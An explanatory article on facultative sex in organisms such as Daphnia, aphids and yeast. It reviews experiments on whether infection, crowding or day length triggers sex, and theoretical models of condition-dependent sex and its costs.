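# Facultative Sex and Diversification Triggered by Stress or Infection

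## Organisms that can both clone and have sex

Facultative sex is the ability of an organism or lineage to reproduce either asexually or sexually. Water fleas, aphids and rotifers (microscopic animals of ponds and lakes) can do both, as can many plants, fungi and algae. Most of them copy themselves for long stretches and have sex only occasionally, often when food runs short or winter approaches. Biologists have long suspected that disease also prompts sex, because a parasite that can infect one copy can probably infect them all, and sex produces offspring that aren't copies. But an organism may have sex during an epidemic for other reasons, and much of the research on the subject is about telling these reasons apart.

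### Copying and shuffling

Most animals carry their genes in two sets, one from each parent. A female that reproduces asexually makes an egg containing both of her sets, and the egg develops without sperm. The daughter has the same genes as her mother, apart from an occasional new mutation. A line of identical individuals descended this way from one ancestor is called a clone.

In sexual reproduction, an egg or sperm carries only one set of chromosomes, which the parent assembles from pieces of its own two sets. This shuffling is called recombination. Because every egg and sperm gets a different assortment, sexually produced offspring differ from their parents and from each other.

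Suppose one water flea carries a gene variant that protects against heat, and a water flea from another clone carries a variant that protects against a gut parasite. Each animal has its variant in only one of its two sets of chromosomes. If both reproduce only by cloning, no descendant will have both variants unless one of the mutations occurs again. If they mate, about a quarter of their offspring inherit both variants, half inherit one, and a quarter inherit neither. Sex can just as easily separate useful variants that one animal already carries together.

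### A year in the life of Daphnia

*Daphnia*, the best-studied water fleas, are transparent crustaceans, mostly a few millimetres long, that filter algae out of standing water. Their life cycle is cyclical parthenogenesis: many asexual generations, interrupted by an occasional sexual one. (Parthenogenesis is development from an unfertilised egg.)

In spring, *Daphnia* females hatch from eggs that have spent the winter in the mud. Each egg came from a mating, so each female is genetically unique, and she founds a clone. Her asexual eggs develop in a brood chamber on her back, and small daughters swim out. According to *Cyclical Parthenogenesis in Daphnia* (Decaestecker, De Meester and Mergeay, 2009), a generation takes nine to eleven days at 20°C, and a female can live for more than two months. The population grows exponentially, while the number of clones falls because some outcompete others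 and some die out by chance.

When conditions worsen, crowding, hunger or a change in day length can prompt *Daphnia* to switch from cloning to sex. Some females begin to produce sons. These sons are also clones of their mothers, which is possible because hormones, not chromosomes, determine sex in *Daphnia*. Other females start to make eggs that have a single set of genes and need sperm. After fertilisation, the embryo develops a little way and stops. Part of the mother's shell forms a tough case around it, called the ephippium, which she sheds when she next moults. Biologists call the contents resting eggs, but they are really embryos in arrested development, as Ebert (2022) points out in *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution*. They survive drying and freezing. The mother can go back to cloning.

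The following spring, some of the resting eggs hatch, always into females, and the cycle starts again. Others stay in the sediment, where they build up over the years like seeds in soil. The oldest egg anyone has hatched was about 700 years old.

Ebert warns that this textbook seasonal cycle describes the ponds of Central Europe, where *Daphnia* research began. Some populations elsewhere swim all winter, and others live in desert pools that hold water only briefly. Some genotypes never produce males.

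### What sex costs

The best-known disadvantage of sex, called the cost of males, is that sexual females produce sons, which lay no eggs. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith set out the argument in the 1970s. For example, if a pond holds 99 sexual females and one that clones, and each leaves four surviving offspring, the cloning female has four daughters, while each sexual female has two daughters and two sons.

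| Generation | Cloning females | Sexual females |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 99 |
| 1 | 4 | 198 |
| 3 | 64 | 792 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,168 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 12,672 |

After seven generations, the descendants of a single cloning female outnumber all the sexual females in the pond. This "twofold cost" assumes that sexual mothers make as many sons as daughters and that the two kinds of female are otherwise alike (Gibson, Delph and Lively, 2017, *The two‐fold cost of sex*). Real sexual organisms are also at a disadvantage because they have to find a mate and because sex breaks up gene combinations that worked.

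In *Daphnia*, the immediate difference between asexual and sexual clutch sizes is far more than twofold. The largest asexual clutch on record for *Daphnia magna*, a common laboratory species, held about 110 eggs, while a sexual clutch holds two at most. A female can't make both at once. In *Daphnia invest in sexual reproduction when its relative costs are reduced*, Gerber, Kokko and colleagues (2018) kept females under midwinter day length for 35 days. Females that made at least one sexual clutch averaged 45 asexual offspring, compared with 54 for females of the same clones that made none. In a growing population the loss is larger, because the daughters not produced would soon have had daughters of their own.

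In the same example, a lineage that clones for nine generations and has sex in the tenth misses one doubling out of ten. It ends up half the size of a line that only cloned, while a line that had sex every generation ends up about a thousandth the size of the clonal line. On average, occasional sex reduces the lineage's growth per generation by about 7%, compared with 50% for constant sex.

The benefit doesn't shrink in the same proportion. One mating can unite the heat-resistant and parasite-resistant variants in a quarter of the offspring, and cloning then multiplies those offspring with the combination intact. Another round of sex might well break it up. This is roughly why a little sex beats none in most models, as *The evolution of obligate sex* (2015) notes in its review of them. This also makes it odd that most animals have sex every time they reproduce. *The fitness effects of delayed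 switching to sex* (2018) calls this a paradox and suggests that switching between the two modes may itself reduce fitness.

### The Red Queen

According to the Red Queen hypothesis, coevolving parasites favour sex because it produces rare, resistant genotypes. Parasites evolve quickly, and those that can infect the most common type of host have the most hosts to infect. As that type declines, a rarer one that the parasites can't yet infect replaces it, becomes common, and is attacked in turn. Sex lets a mother give her daughters new combinations of genes instead of copies of her own genotype, which the parasites are catching up with. The hypothesis requires each strain of parasite to infect some host genotypes and not others. *Allocation, not male resistance, increases male frequency during epidemics* (Hite, Penczykowski and colleagues, 2017) reports that a lake *Daphnia* produced more males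 where there was more fungal disease, even though this host and fungus lack that specificity, so something other than the Red Queen must explain the pattern.

### Three claims about infection and sex

People who say that parasites promote sex may mean any of the following:

- Infection makes an individual switch to sex.
- Genotypes that are easily infected also happen to have more sex, whether or not they are ill.
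- Sexually produced offspring resist parasites better than asexual ones do.

The first of these is a claim about behaviour within a lifetime, and a clone is ideal for testing it. An experimenter infects some members of a clone and not others, gives them all the same food, space and light, and counts the sons and sexual eggs. If the infected animals make more, genetic differences can't be the reason. Hite and colleagues came close to this design. They followed individual females through three clutches and found that infected ones produced a larger share of sons. Producing more sons shows that a mother is investing in sex, but it doesn't establish that more resting eggs will follow.

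Testing whether susceptible genotypes have more sex requires measuring many clones for how readily they have sex, preferably with no parasite present, and how readily they catch the disease. Mitchell, Read and Little (2004), in *The effect of a pathogen epidemic on the genetic structure*, tested 86 clones of *Daphnia magna* from a Scottish farm pond against a bacterium that sterilises its host. The more susceptible clones tended to have more sex, but exposure to the bacterium made no difference to how the animals reproduced. Among the females that could still reproduce, about a fifth carried sexual eggs, whether they had been exposed to no spores, a few or many. The experiment therefore showed a link between susceptibility and sex across genotypes, but no sign that animals switched to sex in response to infection. Someone who only counted animals in ponds could easily miss this distinction,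 since a pond full of susceptible, sex-prone clones would have plenty of both disease and sex.

Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016), in *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, compared how sexual and asexual offspring of the same mothers fared against the same parasites. They collected females carrying sexual eggs from one pond, hatched the eggs, and let the mothers go back to cloning. The two groups of offspring hardly differed when exposed to bacteria collected in the year of the mating, but the sexual offspring did much better against bacteria collected a year later. This is good evidence that sex can be beneficial in the way the Red Queen hypothesis requires. The experiment does not show what had prompted the mothers to have sex, which could have been crowding or the time of year.

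Any of these claims can hold without the others. An infected mother might reproduce sexually and gain nothing, because her sexual offspring are just as susceptible as her asexual ones. In some models, less fit individuals should have more sex whatever has weakened them, so infection matters only because it worsens their condition.

### Why dormancy confuses the matter

In an ordinary *Daphnia* clone, only the sexually produced eggs survive when the pond freezes or dries out, so a clone that never had sex would leave no descendants. It would need sex even if shuffling genes were useless or slightly harmful. Sex in autumn is therefore very weak evidence that *Daphnia* benefit from varied offspring.

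Gerber and Kokko (2018), in *Abandoning the ship using sex, dispersal or dormancy*, describe how an organism can respond to poor conditions by moving elsewhere, waiting or having sex. The *Daphnia* ephippium combines all three, because the new genotypes inside it are produced by sex and lie dormant while wind and water birds carry it to other ponds. An increase in ephippia under stress therefore can't by itself show which of these benefits natural selection has favoured.

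Daphnia's sexually produced resting eggs can also survive an epidemic by lying dormant in the mud. Duncan, Mitchell and Little (2006), in *Parasite-mediated selection and the role of sex and diapause in Daphnia*, sampled the Scottish pond through 2003 and found females with resting eggs only before the summer epidemic, which at its peak infected every animal in their samples. Clones that were carrying resting eggs when collected seemed to be more susceptible. The bacterium grew better in them, although they did not become infected significantly more often. Duncan and colleagues suggest that these genotypes stay susceptible because their eggs miss the epidemic and so avoid selection for resistance. The hatchlings would then bring susceptibility back into the pond every spring, and sex would slow the evolution of resistance.

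This result does not necessarily contradict Auld and colleagues' finding that sexual offspring were more resistant, because the two studies made different comparisons. Duncan and colleagues compared clones that were reproducing sexually to clones that weren't, while Auld and colleagues compared the sexual and asexual offspring of the same mothers. A susceptible clone could benefit considerably from sex and still produce hatchlings that are more susceptible than the animals that survived the epidemic.

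When a pond is full, a mother loses little by skipping an asexual clutch to reproduce sexually, because few newborn daughters survive to breed. Gerber and colleagues sampled 11 Finnish rock pools every few days for two months and found more sexual females after periods of high density, and also when population growth was slow or negative. The swimming populations did not collapse after the density peaks, which suggests that the females were not simply leaving eggs in the mud to survive a coming collapse. Gerber and colleagues also doubt that females reproduce sexually in crowded ponds in order to produce varied offspring. The eggs hatch in a later season, when the pond is no longer crowded, and the crowding when their mothers mated does not predict the conditions they will meet. This argument seems right for crowding but is weaker for parasites, since next year's parasites descend from this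 year's and may still be adapted to the mother's genotype.

Decaestecker and colleagues count at least four separate origins of permanent asexuality in *Daphnia*, and some of these asexual lineages still make dormant eggs. Winter can explain why a female of an ordinary clone has sex in October, but it doesn't explain why the lineages that make dormant eggs without sex haven't taken over every pond. Part of the reason may be that asexual lineages have trouble getting rid of harmful mutations. Decaestecker and colleagues cite genetic evidence that asexual clones of *Daphnia pulex* accumulate such mutations faster than their sexual relatives do.

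The clearest tests of whether infection triggers sex should come from organisms whose sexual offspring start growing at once, such as the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It can fertilise itself or mate with a male, and the young develop straight away in either case, so a worm that mates more when sick is not doing so to produce eggs that can survive the winter.

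## Models in which stressed or infected individuals have more sex

Theorists argue that starving, sick or otherwise struggling organisms should have more sex because this can help the genes that influence how often they have it. A copy of such a gene in a poor genotype will probably die out with that genotype unless sex moves it into a better one. A gene can therefore spread if it makes its carriers have sex when they are doing badly and clone themselves when they are doing well. This can happen even if sex has large disadvantages, doesn't help organisms survive the winter, and doesn't benefit the population as a whole.

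Biologists call sex condition-dependent if its likelihood depends on the state of the individual, and fitness-associated if less fit individuals have it more often than fitter ones. Infection-induced sex is a special case of fitness-associated sex, since infection lowers fitness.

### The trouble with a fixed rate of sex

Theorists usually study how sex evolves by following a modifier gene, which changes how often its carrier has sex or recombines. They take a model population in which everyone has the same version of this gene, add a few individuals with a version that causes more sex, and work out whether the new version spreads. *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex* (Otto, 2009) reviews half a century of such models. In the early ones, selection had already brought the population to equilibrium, and only modifiers that reduced genetic mixing could spread. Otto compares the members of such a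 population to the winners at several poker tables, where someone holding a straight has no reason to shuffle it together with another winner's three queens.

Later models included a steady supply of harmful mutations or a changing environment. In these models, more sex could evolve, but only if the effects of different gene copies combined in specific ways. For example, if a harmful mutation lowers survival by 10% in individuals with two copies, selection keeps sex common in a population where it is already common only if one copy does between 46% and 51% as much damage as two. This range applies even if sex has no inherent disadvantage. Otto calls such conditions "fiddly" and notes that measurements of real genes don't support them. Sex evolves more easily in models of finite populations, where helpful mutations tend to end up in different individuals and sex can bring them together.

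Most of these models assume that every individual is equally likely to have sex. Sex became much easier to explain once theorists dropped that assumption.

### Sex with dead cells

Redfield (1988) was the first to drop the assumption that all individuals are equally likely to have sex, according to Hadany and Otto (2009), *Condition-Dependent Sex and the Rate of Adaptation*. Redfield simulated bacteria that take up DNA from their surroundings, and asked whether this "sex with dead cells" is ever better than no sex at all. The populations evolved a higher average fitness if the bacteria took up DNA mainly when they carried many harmful mutations.

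That benefit to the population doesn't explain how a gene for conditional sex would become common. Gessler and Xu (2000) showed in simulations that a gene promoting recombination in individuals of low fitness can spread. Hadany and Beker (2003) analyzed the process algebraically for haploids, organisms with a single set of chromosomes. In their model, fitness depended on one gene, and a modifier that caused more recombination in carriers of the worse version always spread, even when individuals made large errors in judging their own condition. But recombination carried no penalty in this model, so these errors did little harm.

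Hey (1998) described an earlier form of the idea, using modifiers that increase recombination in everyone. Copies of such a modifier end up next to many different genes. Some of those genes are good, and the modifier becomes more common along with them. A conditional modifier should do better still, because copies that are already next to good genes stay there.

Some models in which the least fit have sex do not test this mechanism. *Strategies for the evolution of sex* presents a computer model in which asexual organisms turn to sex only when mutations have brought them close to death. The sexual organisms also acquire a second set of chromosomes, which masks harmful mutations, and they escape the usual twofold disadvantage of sex. The paper calls this an "unfair advantage", which makes their success hard to interpret.

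### Abandoning ship, step by step

Suppose there are 20,000 single-celled haploids. Half carry a good version of some gene, A, and half carry a harmful version, a. A tenth of each group carry M, a modifier that makes a cell have sex 50% of the time if it has a, but only 10% of the time if it has A. The other cells carry m and have sex 10% of the time whether they have A or a. For now, having sex doesn't reduce a cell's fitness, and the two genes are on different chromosomes. Cells that have sex pair up at random, fuse, shuffle their chromosomes and separate into haploid cells again.

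| Type of cell | Before mating | After mating |
|---|---|---|
| A with M | 1,000 | 1,075 |
| a with M | 1,000 | 925 |
| A with m | 9,000 | 8,925 |
| a with m | 9,000 | 9,075 |

Mating hasn't raised average fitness, since there are still 10,000 A cells. But 75 more copies of M now share a cell with A, and 75 more copies of m share a cell with a. If a tenth of the a cells then die, M's share of the population rises from 10% to about 10.04%. This gain is tiny, but it recurs every generation as long as both A and a remain.

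Biologists call this the abandon-ship mechanism, where the ship is the poor genotype. Hadany and Otto assume only that the organism has some internal gauge of stress, such as a hormone or, in a single-celled organism, a chemical signal of starvation. The organism doesn't have to detect which version of the gene it carries or judge its mates.

The mechanism does need some fit individuals to keep mating. If only a cells had sex in the example, they would find only each other, and no copy of M could ever move next to A. (This is less of a problem in real organisms, because two struggling individuals usually have different things wrong with them.)

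If sex reduces fitness (the cost of sex), mutations that reduce sex in the fittest individuals spread, because a modifier in those individuals does not benefit from moving to another genome. A modifier copy that shares a cell with a harmful gene does benefit. Selection will eventually remove the harmful gene and whatever always travels with it, so the copy will have descendants in the long run only if it moves. Mutations that increase sex in unfit individuals can therefore spread under almost any cost of sex. Hadany and Otto made this argument in 2007, and it is the main reason theorists take conditional sex seriously as an answer to the cost of sex.

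### Why it matters that animals have two sets of chromosomes

Water fleas, like most animals, are diploid, meaning they have two sets of chromosomes. Agrawal, Hadany and Otto (2005) found that diploidy greatly affects conditional recombination, though it turned out to affect conditional sex much less.

Sex mixes genes in two ways (Agrawal, 2006). Recombination changes which versions of different genes are on the same chromosome, and segregation changes which chromosomes are in the same individual.

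Suppose a diploid in poor condition carries M on one of its two copies of a chromosome. Its poor condition suggests that something is wrong with its genes, but doesn't show which copy is worse. Recombination that moves M to the other copy is therefore as likely to move it from the better copy to the worse, which Otto compares to jumping onto a sinking ship, as from the worse to the better, so on average M gains nothing.

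Conditional sex doesn't have this problem, because its effect depends on how the individual compares with its likely mates. An individual in poor condition has, on average, worse genes than the partner it will meet. If it clones itself, M stays with both of its chromosome sets. If it has sex, M goes into an egg or sperm with one of those sets and joins a set from a mate that probably has better genes. For example, a female with two copies of a can only make clones with two copies of a, but if she mates with a male with two copies of A, all of their offspring have one of each.

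So the theory supports a narrower claim for diploids than for haploids. The abandon-ship mechanism can explain why a sick water flea switches from cloning to mating, but not why an animal that always has sex would recombine more when it is sick.

### What the population gains

A gene can spread without doing its carriers' population any good. Hadany and Otto therefore asked a separate question, which is whether populations with fitness-associated sex adapt faster to a new environment. Their simplest model again has haploids and one gene with two versions. It uses these quantities:

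- s is the disadvantage of the harmful version. For every A carrier that survives to reproduce, only 1 − s carriers of a do.
- σ₁ is the probability that a surviving A carrier reproduces sexually rather than asexually, and σ₂ is the same probability for an a carrier. Sex is fitness-associated when σ₁ is smaller than σ₂.
- c is the cost of sex. Sexual reproduction yields 1 − c offspring for each one that asexual reproduction would have yielded.

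A surviving A carrier clones itself with probability 1 − σ₁ and has sex with probability σ₁. On average it leaves (1 − σ₁) + (1 − c)σ₁ copies of A, which simplifies to 1 − cσ₁. Mating moves copies of A from cell to cell but doesn't turn any of them into a, so there is nothing else to count. By the same reasoning a surviving a carrier leaves 1 − cσ₂ copies of a, and only a fraction 1 − s of the a carriers survive. So every generation multiplies the ratio of A carriers to a carriers by

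(1 − cσ₁) / [(1 − s)(1 − cσ₂)]

For example, the harmful version might lower survival by 2% (s = 0.02) and sex might lower fitness by 5% (c = 0.05). If A carriers have sex 10% of the time (σ₁ = 0.1) and a carriers 50% of the time (σ₂ = 0.5), the multiplier is 0.995 / (0.98 × 0.975), or about 1.041. If everyone had sex at the same rate, the two terms containing c would cancel and leave 1 / 0.98, or about 1.020.

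The increase from 1.020 to 1.041 halves the time A takes to spread. If A starts out in 0.5% of the population, it takes about 262 generations to reach 50% when everyone has sex at the same rate, and about 131 when sex is fitness-associated. This is because carriers of a have sex 40 percentage points more often and so lose an extra 2% of their offspring to the cost of sex (0.05 × 0.4), as much as they lose to natural selection.

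If sex does not reduce fitness (c = 0), the multiplier is 1 / (1 − s) whatever the values of σ₁ and σ₂, so the population adapts exactly as fast as it would with no sex at all. M still spreads in this case, as the table above shows, because its copies end up in fitter genetic backgrounds. Any benefit to the population is a by-product, and in this model it arises only because sex reduces fitness, which Hadany and Otto call ironic.

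Faster adaptation doesn't necessarily mean faster growth, though. The formula tracks the ratio of A to a, not the number of organisms. Early in the example, when nearly everyone carries a, sex reduces the population's offspring by about 2.5% every generation. A becomes more common partly because carriers of a leave fewer descendants. An already small population might not withstand this loss. However, Hadany and Otto's 2007 paper showed that once a population has reached a balance between selection and recurring harmful mutations, its average fitness can be higher with fitness-associated sex than with uniform sex or none.

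The same effect may occur in viruses. In a model by Leontiev and colleagues (2008), drug resistance evolved faster if drug-sensitive viruses were more likely to let a second virus into the same cell, especially if sharing a cell reduced their fitness.

### When conditional sex slows adaptation

In diploids, conditional sex can speed up or slow down adaptation, even if sex carries no fitness disadvantage. Heterozygotes, which have one copy of A and one of a, partly hide the harmful copy from selection, so selection is less effective when they are common. Cloning preserves heterozygotes, whereas mating between them produces some offspring with two copies of A and some with two copies of a. The speed of adaptation therefore depends on how much sex heterozygotes have compared to other individuals.

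Hadany and Otto found that the dividing line is the geometric mean of the rates of sex in the other two groups, which is the square root of their product. If AA individuals have sex 10% of the time and aa individuals 90% of the time, the geometric mean is 30%. Their equations then give the following results for a population in which A and a are equally common, selection is weak, sex is free and one copy of a does half the harm of two:

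| How often heterozygotes have sex | Heterozygotes in the population | Speed of adaptation compared with uniform sex |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | Half |
| 30% | 50% | The same |
| 90% | 25% | One and a half times |

Adaptation is likely to be slow if heterozygotes are nearly as healthy as AA individuals and so clone themselves nearly as much. This should happen if the helpful version of the gene is dominant, meaning one copy is almost as good as two. If the helpful version is recessive, heterozygotes do badly, have a lot of sex and speed up adaptation.

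Any appreciable cost of sex outweighs this effect, because the cost again falls mostly on carriers of a. In Hadany and Otto's simulations, with 2% selection against the harmful version, a cost of only 1% was enough to make adaptation faster with fitness-associated sex. They conclude that fitness-associated sex fails to speed up adaptation only if heterozygotes have less sex than the geometric mean and sex has almost no cost. Sex is so costly in *Daphnia* that this exception probably doesn't matter much there.

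### When the stress is a parasite

So far A has always been better than a. Under the Red Queen hypothesis, parasites keep changing which genotype does best, but models of this hypothesis have supported sex less than one might expect.

Otto describes two difficulties. In haploids, high rates of recombination evolve only if the successful gene combinations keep changing within two to five generations, which requires strong selection. In diploids, segregation during sex breaks up pairs of different versions of a resistance gene. A host with such a pair can often recognise more kinds of parasite than a host with two identical versions, so it does well whichever parasites are around. When Agrawal and Otto (2006) simulated recombination and segregation together, the harm from segregation often outweighed any benefit from recombination, and the frequency of sex declined. However, sex evolves readily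 in models where the young catch parasites from their parents or other relatives, because offspring that differ from their relatives may resist the family's disease.

These models treated sick and healthy hosts alike. Mostowy and Engelstädter (2012), whom Hite and colleagues cite alongside Hadany and Otto for the abandon-ship hypothesis, modelled a modifier gene that can set different rates of sex for infected and uninfected hosts. The hosts, which are haploid in one version of the model and diploid in another, coevolve with haploid parasites. Mostowy and Engelstädter compared how well various strategies spread.

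Sex that depended on infection did better than sex that didn't in the large majority of conditions examined. The reasons given include the abandon-ship mechanism, which works for infected hosts much as it does for carriers of *a*, and an immediate benefit to the offspring. An infected host has a combination of genes that at least one current parasite can get past, so breaking it up is less of a loss than breaking up the genes of a host that has stayed healthy. In diploids, these advantages often outweighed the harm from segregation.

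In a minority of conditions, tying sex to infection gave no advantage even in this model. The comparison is also between two ways of having sex, so a gene for infection-induced sex could outcompete a gene for sex at a constant rate and still lose to a gene for no sex at all.

The argument also requires that a host's genes affect its chance of being infected. If a parasite infects hosts at random, infected hosts have the same genes on average as everyone else, and a modifier gains no advantage by leaving those genes behind. But the abandon-ship mechanism, unlike the Red Queen, doesn't require parasites to specialise in particular genotypes. It's enough if some genotypes are worse than others at resisting every strain, which is why Hite and colleagues could consider it for their lake *Daphnia*.

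Hadany and Otto cite the susceptible, sex-prone clones from the Scottish farm pond as an example of stress being associated with sex. The example is doubtful because exposure to the bacterium did not change how those clones reproduced.

### Slow growth makes sex cheap

A simpler explanation for sex under stress is that stressed organisms give up less by having it. Baker's yeast is a single-celled fungus that clones itself by budding and has sex when stressed. It can divide in about 90 minutes, but according to Otto, it takes days to switch to meiosis, the kind of cell division that makes haploid cells for mating. A well-fed yeast cell that has sex therefore misses many rounds of division, while a starving cell wouldn't have divided much anyway.

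*A comparison of sexual and asexual replication strategies in a simplified model* (Tannenbaum, 2007) presents a mathematical model of yeast cells with two chromosomes, each of which either works or doesn't. A cell with two working chromosomes grows fastest, a cell with one grows more slowly, and a cell with none doesn't grow. Each time a cell divides, it may miscopy a chromosome and break it. In the asexual life cycle, the cell splits in two, while in the sexual one it produces four haploid cells, which grow and divide until they meet a partner and fuse.

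Tannenbaum defines the cost of sex as the time a haploid cell needs to find a partner divided by the time a cell needs to grow. If it takes an hour to find a partner and 90 minutes to grow, the cost is two-thirds. If hunger slows growth to 30 hours and the search still takes an hour, the cost falls by a factor of 20, to one-thirtieth.

When the cost is negligible, a population whose cells fuse only with partners that have a working chromosome always grows at least as fast as an asexual one. Real cells may not be this selective. *Selective advantage for sexual reproduction with random haploid fusion* (2007), which presents a related model, points out that judging a partner's genes is difficult and takes time, which could cancel the whole advantage. If cells fuse at random, the sexual population grows faster only when copying errors are fairly common, and at most about 1.4 times as fast as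 the asexual one. When copying is nearly perfect, the asexual population can grow faster.

*Sexual replication in the quasispecies model* reaches a similar conclusion about growth and adds that high population density favours sex, because partners are easier to find. Crowding could therefore reduce the disadvantage of sex in two ways, by slowing growth and shortening the search for a mate. This fits Gerber and colleagues' finding that water fleas in Finnish rock pools included more sexual females when they were crowded or their numbers were barely growing.

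The weak point of the yeast models is the benefit of sex, which comes from clearing out harmful mutations. *Diploidy and the selective advantage for sexual reproduction in unicellular organisms* (Kleiman and Tannenbaum, 2009) models cells with many genes. Sex had an advantage over cloning when every gene was on its own chromosome, but not when all the genes were on one pair of chromosomes. Real yeast, with 16 kinds of chromosome, are somewhere in between.

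In Kleiman and Tannenbaum's model, the advantage of sex depends on μ, the number of new mutations per copy of the genome. An asexual population has an average fitness of 2e^(−μ) − 1, where 1 is the fitness of a cell without defects. It dies out if μ is above 0.69, and they put μ at about 3 for humans. If every gene is on its own chromosome, the average fitness of a sexual population approaches e^(−2μ) as the harm done by each defect becomes small. For yeast they put μ at about 0.01, which gives 0.9801 for cloning and 0.9802 for sex. An advantage of one part in ten thousand is too small to justify much searching for a mate, so yeast probably don't have sex just to get rid of mutations, at least in this limiting case. But whatever they gain from sex, they still give up less to get it when they are growing slowly.

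Tannenbaum also compares whole populations, assuming that the one that grows fastest will drive out the others. This does not show whether a gene for switching to sex under stress would spread within a mixed population, which the modifier models do show.

### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations may be true at once. Hadany and Otto themselves note that fitness-associated sex has extra advantages, because individuals give up less by having sex in lean times and, in some species, sex produces tougher or more mobile offspring. But the abandon-ship mechanism should depend on whether an individual has worse genes than its potential mates, while the lean-times explanation should depend on how fast the individual can grow, whatever the reason.

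Both explanations predict that starving a whole culture will induce sex, so that experiment can't distinguish them. Starvation slows the growth of every cell, so each loses little growth by having sex. And if cells evolved to have more sex under stress because stress usually accompanies poor genes, they will do so when starved even if they are all genetically identical.

Otto proposes taking lines that have adapted to different conditions and testing each in its own environment and in the other's. If the abandon-ship hypothesis is right, each line should have more sex in the environment to which it is badly adapted. This is a better test, but a badly adapted line will usually also grow slowly, and so lose little reproduction by spending time on sex. A more informative test would compare a line that is well adapted to a poor environment with a line that is badly adapted to a rich one, choosing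 the environments so that both grow at the same speed. If the frequency of sex depends only on the reproduction lost to the time it takes, the two lines should have sex equally often.

*When growth becomes risky*, a recent review of stress-driven sex in fungi, also sets a high standard of evidence. The review notes that fission yeast mate when they run out of nitrogen, but that this alone doesn't demonstrate fitness-associated sex in the evolutionary sense. Demonstrating it would require measuring the fitness of particular genotypes, determining how recombination affects them, and testing how the offspring perform under the stress that triggered the mating.

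### Why isn't conditional sex everywhere?

If conditional sex evolves so easily, it ought to be common. Mostowy and Engelstädter end their paper by asking why infection-induced sex is not common. Ram and Hadany raise the same question about conditional sex in general in their review, *Condition-dependent sex* (2016). The support they find for the theory comes from microbes, fungi and plants, but not animals.

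Part of the answer is that most animals can't switch, because they have sex every time they reproduce. But this raises the question of why they always have sex, which the models make harder to answer. As Hadany and Otto point out, none of the advantages they describe would exist if everyone reproduced sexually. A mutant that has sex only in bad times could avoid most of the disadvantages of sex, so it is unclear why fit individuals would keep having it.

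In *Sexual selection and the evolution of obligatory sex*, Hadany and Beker (2007) proposed that sexual selection could favor constant sex. Males with good genes may father far more offspring than other males, an advantage lost to organisms that mostly clone themselves. In their model, a gene for constant sex can take over a facultatively sexual population if harmful mutations are frequent enough and competition for mates is strong enough, in some cases despite a twofold cost of sex. The facultative organisms in the main calculation reproduced asexually 99% of the time. The gene spread less easily when they mated more often, and Hadany and Beker caution that assuming free recombination exaggerates the effect when they rarely mate.

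In a later model, described in *The evolution of obligate sex*, the gene that spread was again not always the one that made the population fittest. In some runs, the gene for constant sex took over although it left the population slightly less fit, apparently because males carrying it fathered so many of the young. In others, it died out although a population of constant sexuals would have been fitter. Organisms that only occasionally had sex could get good genes by mating with the constant sexuals, and they gave up less to get them. In all these cases, average fitness differed by less than 5%.

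Competition for mates might explain why so many animals stopped reproducing clonally, but it doesn't explain why an animal that can still reproduce either clonally or sexually, such as *Daphnia*, would not switch to sex when it falls ill. There are several possible reasons, and most involve factors that the models leave out.

Sick animals may be unable to have sex. In Hadany and Otto's model, the cost of sex, c, is the same for every individual, but an animal that is short of energy may find it harder than a healthy one to produce resting eggs or look for a mate. The argument that a modifier in a bad genotype should move to another at almost any value of c applies only if the animal can have sex. An animal infected with a sterilising bacterium would have to do so before the infection sterilises it.

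Poor condition may also be an unreliable sign of poor genes. A water flea can be hungry because it hatched where there was little food. Hadany and Beker (2003) found that conditional recombination spreads even when individuals misjudge their condition, but they assumed that recombination doesn't reduce fitness. If sex does reduce fitness, individuals with good genes lose fitness whenever poor condition triggers it. If most illness is bad luck, a gene for infection-induced sex will mostly incur that loss while leaving good genotypes.

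Infection-induced sex may be more common than has been recorded. When crowding already causes nearly all the animals in a pond to have sex, the infected ones don't stand out, so detecting the effect requires controlled infections within a single clone.

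## Crowding, hunger and day length as triggers in water fleas, rotifers and aphids

Biologists can make uninfected water fleas, rotifers and aphids switch from cloning to sex by lengthening the nights, crowding the animals or reducing their food. Which trigger or combination works depends on the species. The effects are easy to mistake for those of infection, because sick populations are often also crowded and hungry.

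Lengthening nights mean that winter is coming, even if an animal is still healthy and well fed, whereas hunger means that conditions are already bad. If sex is mainly a way to produce eggs that survive the winter, it should start before conditions get bad, because the eggs take time to make. If it is a way for genes to leave poor genotypes (the abandon-ship mechanism), it should start in individuals that are doing badly, while healthy neighbours keep reproducing clonally.

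### Aphids and long nights

Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap. In spring and summer, females clone themselves, giving birth to live daughters. In autumn, most species in places with cold winters produce males and egg-laying females. These mate, and their eggs survive frosts that kill the adults.

In aphids, the main trigger is the length of the night. In 1924 S. Marcovitch reported that strawberry root aphids kept under artificially short days produced sexual forms months ahead of schedule. This was the first good evidence that day length controls an animal's life cycle. From the 1950s on, Anthony Lees studied the response in the vetch aphid, *Megoura viciae*. At 15°C, mothers switched from producing daughters that reproduce clonally to producing daughters that lay eggs once nights were longer than about nine and a half hours. Light in the middle of a long night could cancel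 the night's effect, which shows that aphids measure the darkness and not just the daylight. When Lees aimed fine beams of light at different parts of the body, the most sensitive spot was on the head, above the brain. The light seems to act directly on the brain, not through the eyes.

Cool weather favours the switch to sex. Above about 23°C, Lees's aphids kept cloning however long the nights were. Nights are also long in early spring, when an aphid has the whole growing season ahead of it and would lose a great deal by having sex. Lees found that lineages newly hatched from eggs do not respond to long nights for about three months at 15°C, no matter how many generations pass in that time.

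In the pea aphid, a common laboratory species, the response takes several generations. A young female exposed to long nights bears daughters that are still clones. Those daughters bear males and egg-laying females, which then mate. The eggs that survive the winter are therefore the great-grandchildren of the female that first experienced the long nights. At autumn temperatures this process takes more than a month, so aphids must start switching well before the first frost.

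Where winters are mild, some aphid lineages have lost sexual reproduction and clone themselves all year, whatever the day length. Other lineages produce both sexual and asexual offspring in autumn, so that some survive whether the winter is hard or mild.

### Wings without sex

Crowding and enemies are known to induce wings in aphids, though people sometimes say they induce sex. Most summer aphids are wingless. When wingless mothers keep bumping into each other on a crowded plant, more of their daughters grow wings, fly to another plant and keep cloning themselves there.

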